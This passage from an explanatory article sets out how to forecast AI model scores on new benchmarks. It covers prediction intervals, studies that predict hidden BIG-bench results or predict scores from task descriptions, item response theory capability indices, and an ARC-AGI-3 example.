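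A forecast of "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" would have been ambiguous, because Astra's scores with the two harnesses were 37 points apart. The foundation originally planned to keep harness results off its official leaderboard, but it now publishes both scores with labels.

### A range for one more benchmark

When a developer has results from several benchmarks, the usual way to express a forecast for the next one is a prediction interval. Suppose that a new version of a model gains 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 points on five benchmarks. The mean gain is 6 points, and the standard deviation of the five gains, s, is 3.81. For k benchmarks, the two kinds of interval are

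confidence interval for the mean gain: mean ± t · s · √(1/k)

prediction interval for the next gain: mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in s, which is estimated from few results. For a 95% interval from five benchmarks, t is 2.78. The confidence interval then runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points, and the prediction interval runs from −5.6 to 17.6.

The extra 1 under the square root accounts for the difference between the two. The mean gain is uncertain because the developer has only five benchmarks, and the next benchmark will also differ from the mean, just as the first five did. Adding benchmarks reduces only the uncertainty about the mean. The next table keeps the mean and standard deviation the same and changes the number of benchmarks.

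| Benchmarks | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 to 10.7 | −5.6 to 17.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 to 7.8 | −2.2 to 14.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 to 6.8 | −1.6 to 13.6 |

Across the original five benchmarks, the mean gain is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Yet the same data imply about a one-in-nine chance that the new version will do worse than the old one on the next benchmark. Even with an unlimited number of benchmarks, that chance would be about 6%, because the new version really would do worse on some of them.

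The calculation assumes that gains follow a normal distribution, but five numbers are too few to check this. The assumption is doubtful when scores are near 0% or 100%, because a model that scores 97% can't gain 12 points and a model that scores 0.2% can't lose more than 0.2.

It also assumes that the next benchmark is about as long as the others. Suppose the first five have so many questions that their sampling error is negligible, while the next has 100 questions, 10% of which switch between right and wrong from one version to the other. The gain on the new benchmark then has a standard error of 3.2 points from the choice of questions alone, and the prediction interval widens to roughly −8.5 to 20.5.

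The most important assumption is that the new benchmark is like the old ones, as if all six were random draws from the same collection. ARC-AGI-3's designers changed the format, the abilities required and the scoring from ARC-AGI-2, and they deliberately looked for tasks that the best models couldn't do. No formula based on gains on earlier benchmarks accounts for these changes.

With only one comparable benchmark, s can't be calculated, so there is no prediction interval. With two, t rises to 12.7. If a model gained 4 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other, the prediction interval for a third would run from −17 to 27 points.

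### Filling gaps in a table of results

Some researchers have tested forecasts by hiding results they already had. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks contributed by many research groups. The results covered 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

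How well it did depended on which results were hidden.

| Hidden results | R² |
|---|---|
| A random selection | over 0.95 |
| All results for certain model families on certain tasks | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. Hiding a random selection of scores makes them easy to predict, because the network may have been given the same model's score on the same task with one more example in the prompt.

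The second row is closer to a real forecast, but the network already had data on the same tasks and model families. To predict PaLM's score on an arithmetic task, it could use PaLM's results on other tasks and other families' results on that task, which gave evidence of how hard the task was. Nobody had such evidence for ARC-AGI-3 before March 2026, because no leading model had yet been tested on it.

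In the last two rows, the forecast is for a model larger than any other in its family. Developers are usually in this position when they want to know how their next, stronger model will do. For the largest PaLM model, the typical error (the root mean square) was 27 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The evidence comes from only two models from 2020 to 2022, which differed greatly, so it doesn't give a general error rate for such forecasts.

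When Ye and colleagues added a tenth of the largest PaLM model's results to the training data, R² for predictions of the remaining results rose from 0.15 to 0.68. For the largest GPT-3 model, it rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Running a new model on a small sample of tasks may therefore improve a forecast more than using a better statistical method would.

Most of the variation in these scores is between easy and hard tasks or between small and large models, so the network could have a high R² without being able to predict the gain from one version to the next. With an R² of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 22 points in the scores, the typical error is about 5 points, and a new version's whole gain is often no larger than that. Ye's group didn't test predictions of gains.

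The neural network was better at predicting exact scores, while methods based on decision trees were often better at ranking the models and settings on each task. The tree methods made more large errors, which lower R² considerably but affect rankings less.

The choice of tasks can also reverse the predicted ranking of two models. Ye and colleagues used results from the 24 BIG-bench Hard tasks to predict how two models would compare on the full BIG-bench collection. The forecast favoured a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's BIG-G family over GPT-3 Large, but GPT-3 Large scored higher on 30.4% of the tasks and lower on 14.3%, with the rest tied. A different set of 24 tasks, chosen for its ability to predict results on the others, gave the correct ranking.

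### Forecasts from a written description

A forecast for a truly new benchmark can't use other models' results on it. Park, Mendes and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict a score from a description alone in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025). They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test with the help of a language model. They removed the dataset's name, the numerical results and any summary statistics from each description, and asked other models, including GPT-5, to guess the score.

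On results published in 2025, GPT-5's guesses were off by 14.8 points on average, while always guessing the average score would have given an error of 23.0. These results came out after GPT-5's training data ended, so it is unlikely to have memorized them. It did almost as well on newly introduced datasets (an error of 15.1 points) as on established ones (14.7). Seven doctoral students who tried 20 descriptions each were off by 19.6 points on average. Always guessing the average on their sample would have given an error of 21.7.

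GPT-5's predictions thus gave useful information about how hard a task would be, but were not accurate enough to forecast a particular score. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval would extend about 36 points either side of the predicted score. For a prediction of 50%, the interval would run from about 14% to 86%.

Park and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could predict on which of two parts of a dataset the same model would score higher. GPT-5 did much better than chance, and it was more accurate when the true difference was large. Such predictions could help someone decide which of several planned benchmarks would be hardest. The test doesn't show that GPT-5 can predict which of two models will score higher on a new benchmark.

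The study also can't show whether descriptions would help to predict gains, because its only targets were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Researchers had already documented the strengths and weaknesses of both models at length, and no such record exists for a developer's next model.

### What one number for ability can predict

A capability index summarises a model's results on many benchmarks as a single number. One way to build an index comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

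1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies an equation of the same form to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

The equation shows why an index predicts the order of models better than it predicts their scores or gains. Suppose a new version raises a model's ability from 0 to 1. The next table applies the equation to three invented benchmarks.

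| Benchmark | a | b | Old version (%) | New version (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| Very hard | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Sharp threshold | 4 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 88.1 | 76.2 |

The new version scores higher on all three, because a higher θ always gives a higher score when a is positive. An index can therefore predict the order of two models without any information about the new benchmark, provided that one kind of ability determines the results. Predicting a score or a gain also requires a and b for the new benchmark, which forecasters have to estimate from models already tested on it or guess from a description.

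There is some evidence that such estimates help predict how models will rank. Hardy's group estimated ability from agent benchmarks, and its estimates agreed with rankings on four outside benchmarks better than a plain average did, though the samples were small. Hofmann and colleagues estimated models' abilities from one benchmark and predicted their ranks on another meant to measure the same thing, such as common sense. With only ten questions per benchmark, their method's predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing questions. With 143 questions, the average error was 8.6 places, almost the same as for a different earlier method (8.7).

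Most of the models in that test were copies of six LLMs saved at different points during training, so their abilities differed far more than those of rival commercial models do. Using a single ability for all six benchmarks also worked less well than using a separate ability for each, so any index may predict results poorly on a very different kind of task.

The ARC-AGI scores show how wrong a forecast can be when the forecaster has to guess a. Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 knew Claude Opus 4.6's scores on both benchmarks but knew Claude Opus 5's score only on ARC-AGI-2, where the log-odds of success rose by 1.21 between the two models. If the forecaster had assumed that a was the same for both benchmarks, they would have expected the same rise on ARC-AGI-3 and predicted a score of 1.7% for Opus 5. Its actual score was 30.16%. The forecast would have put the two models in the right order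 but missed nearly all of the gain.

The calculation is rough, because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't simply a share of successes and the effort settings for Opus 4.6 may have differed between the tests. But the launch results couldn't have provided a better value for a, because the four models the foundation listed all scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. That range is too narrow and too close to zero to show how steeply scores would rise once models began to learn how the games work.
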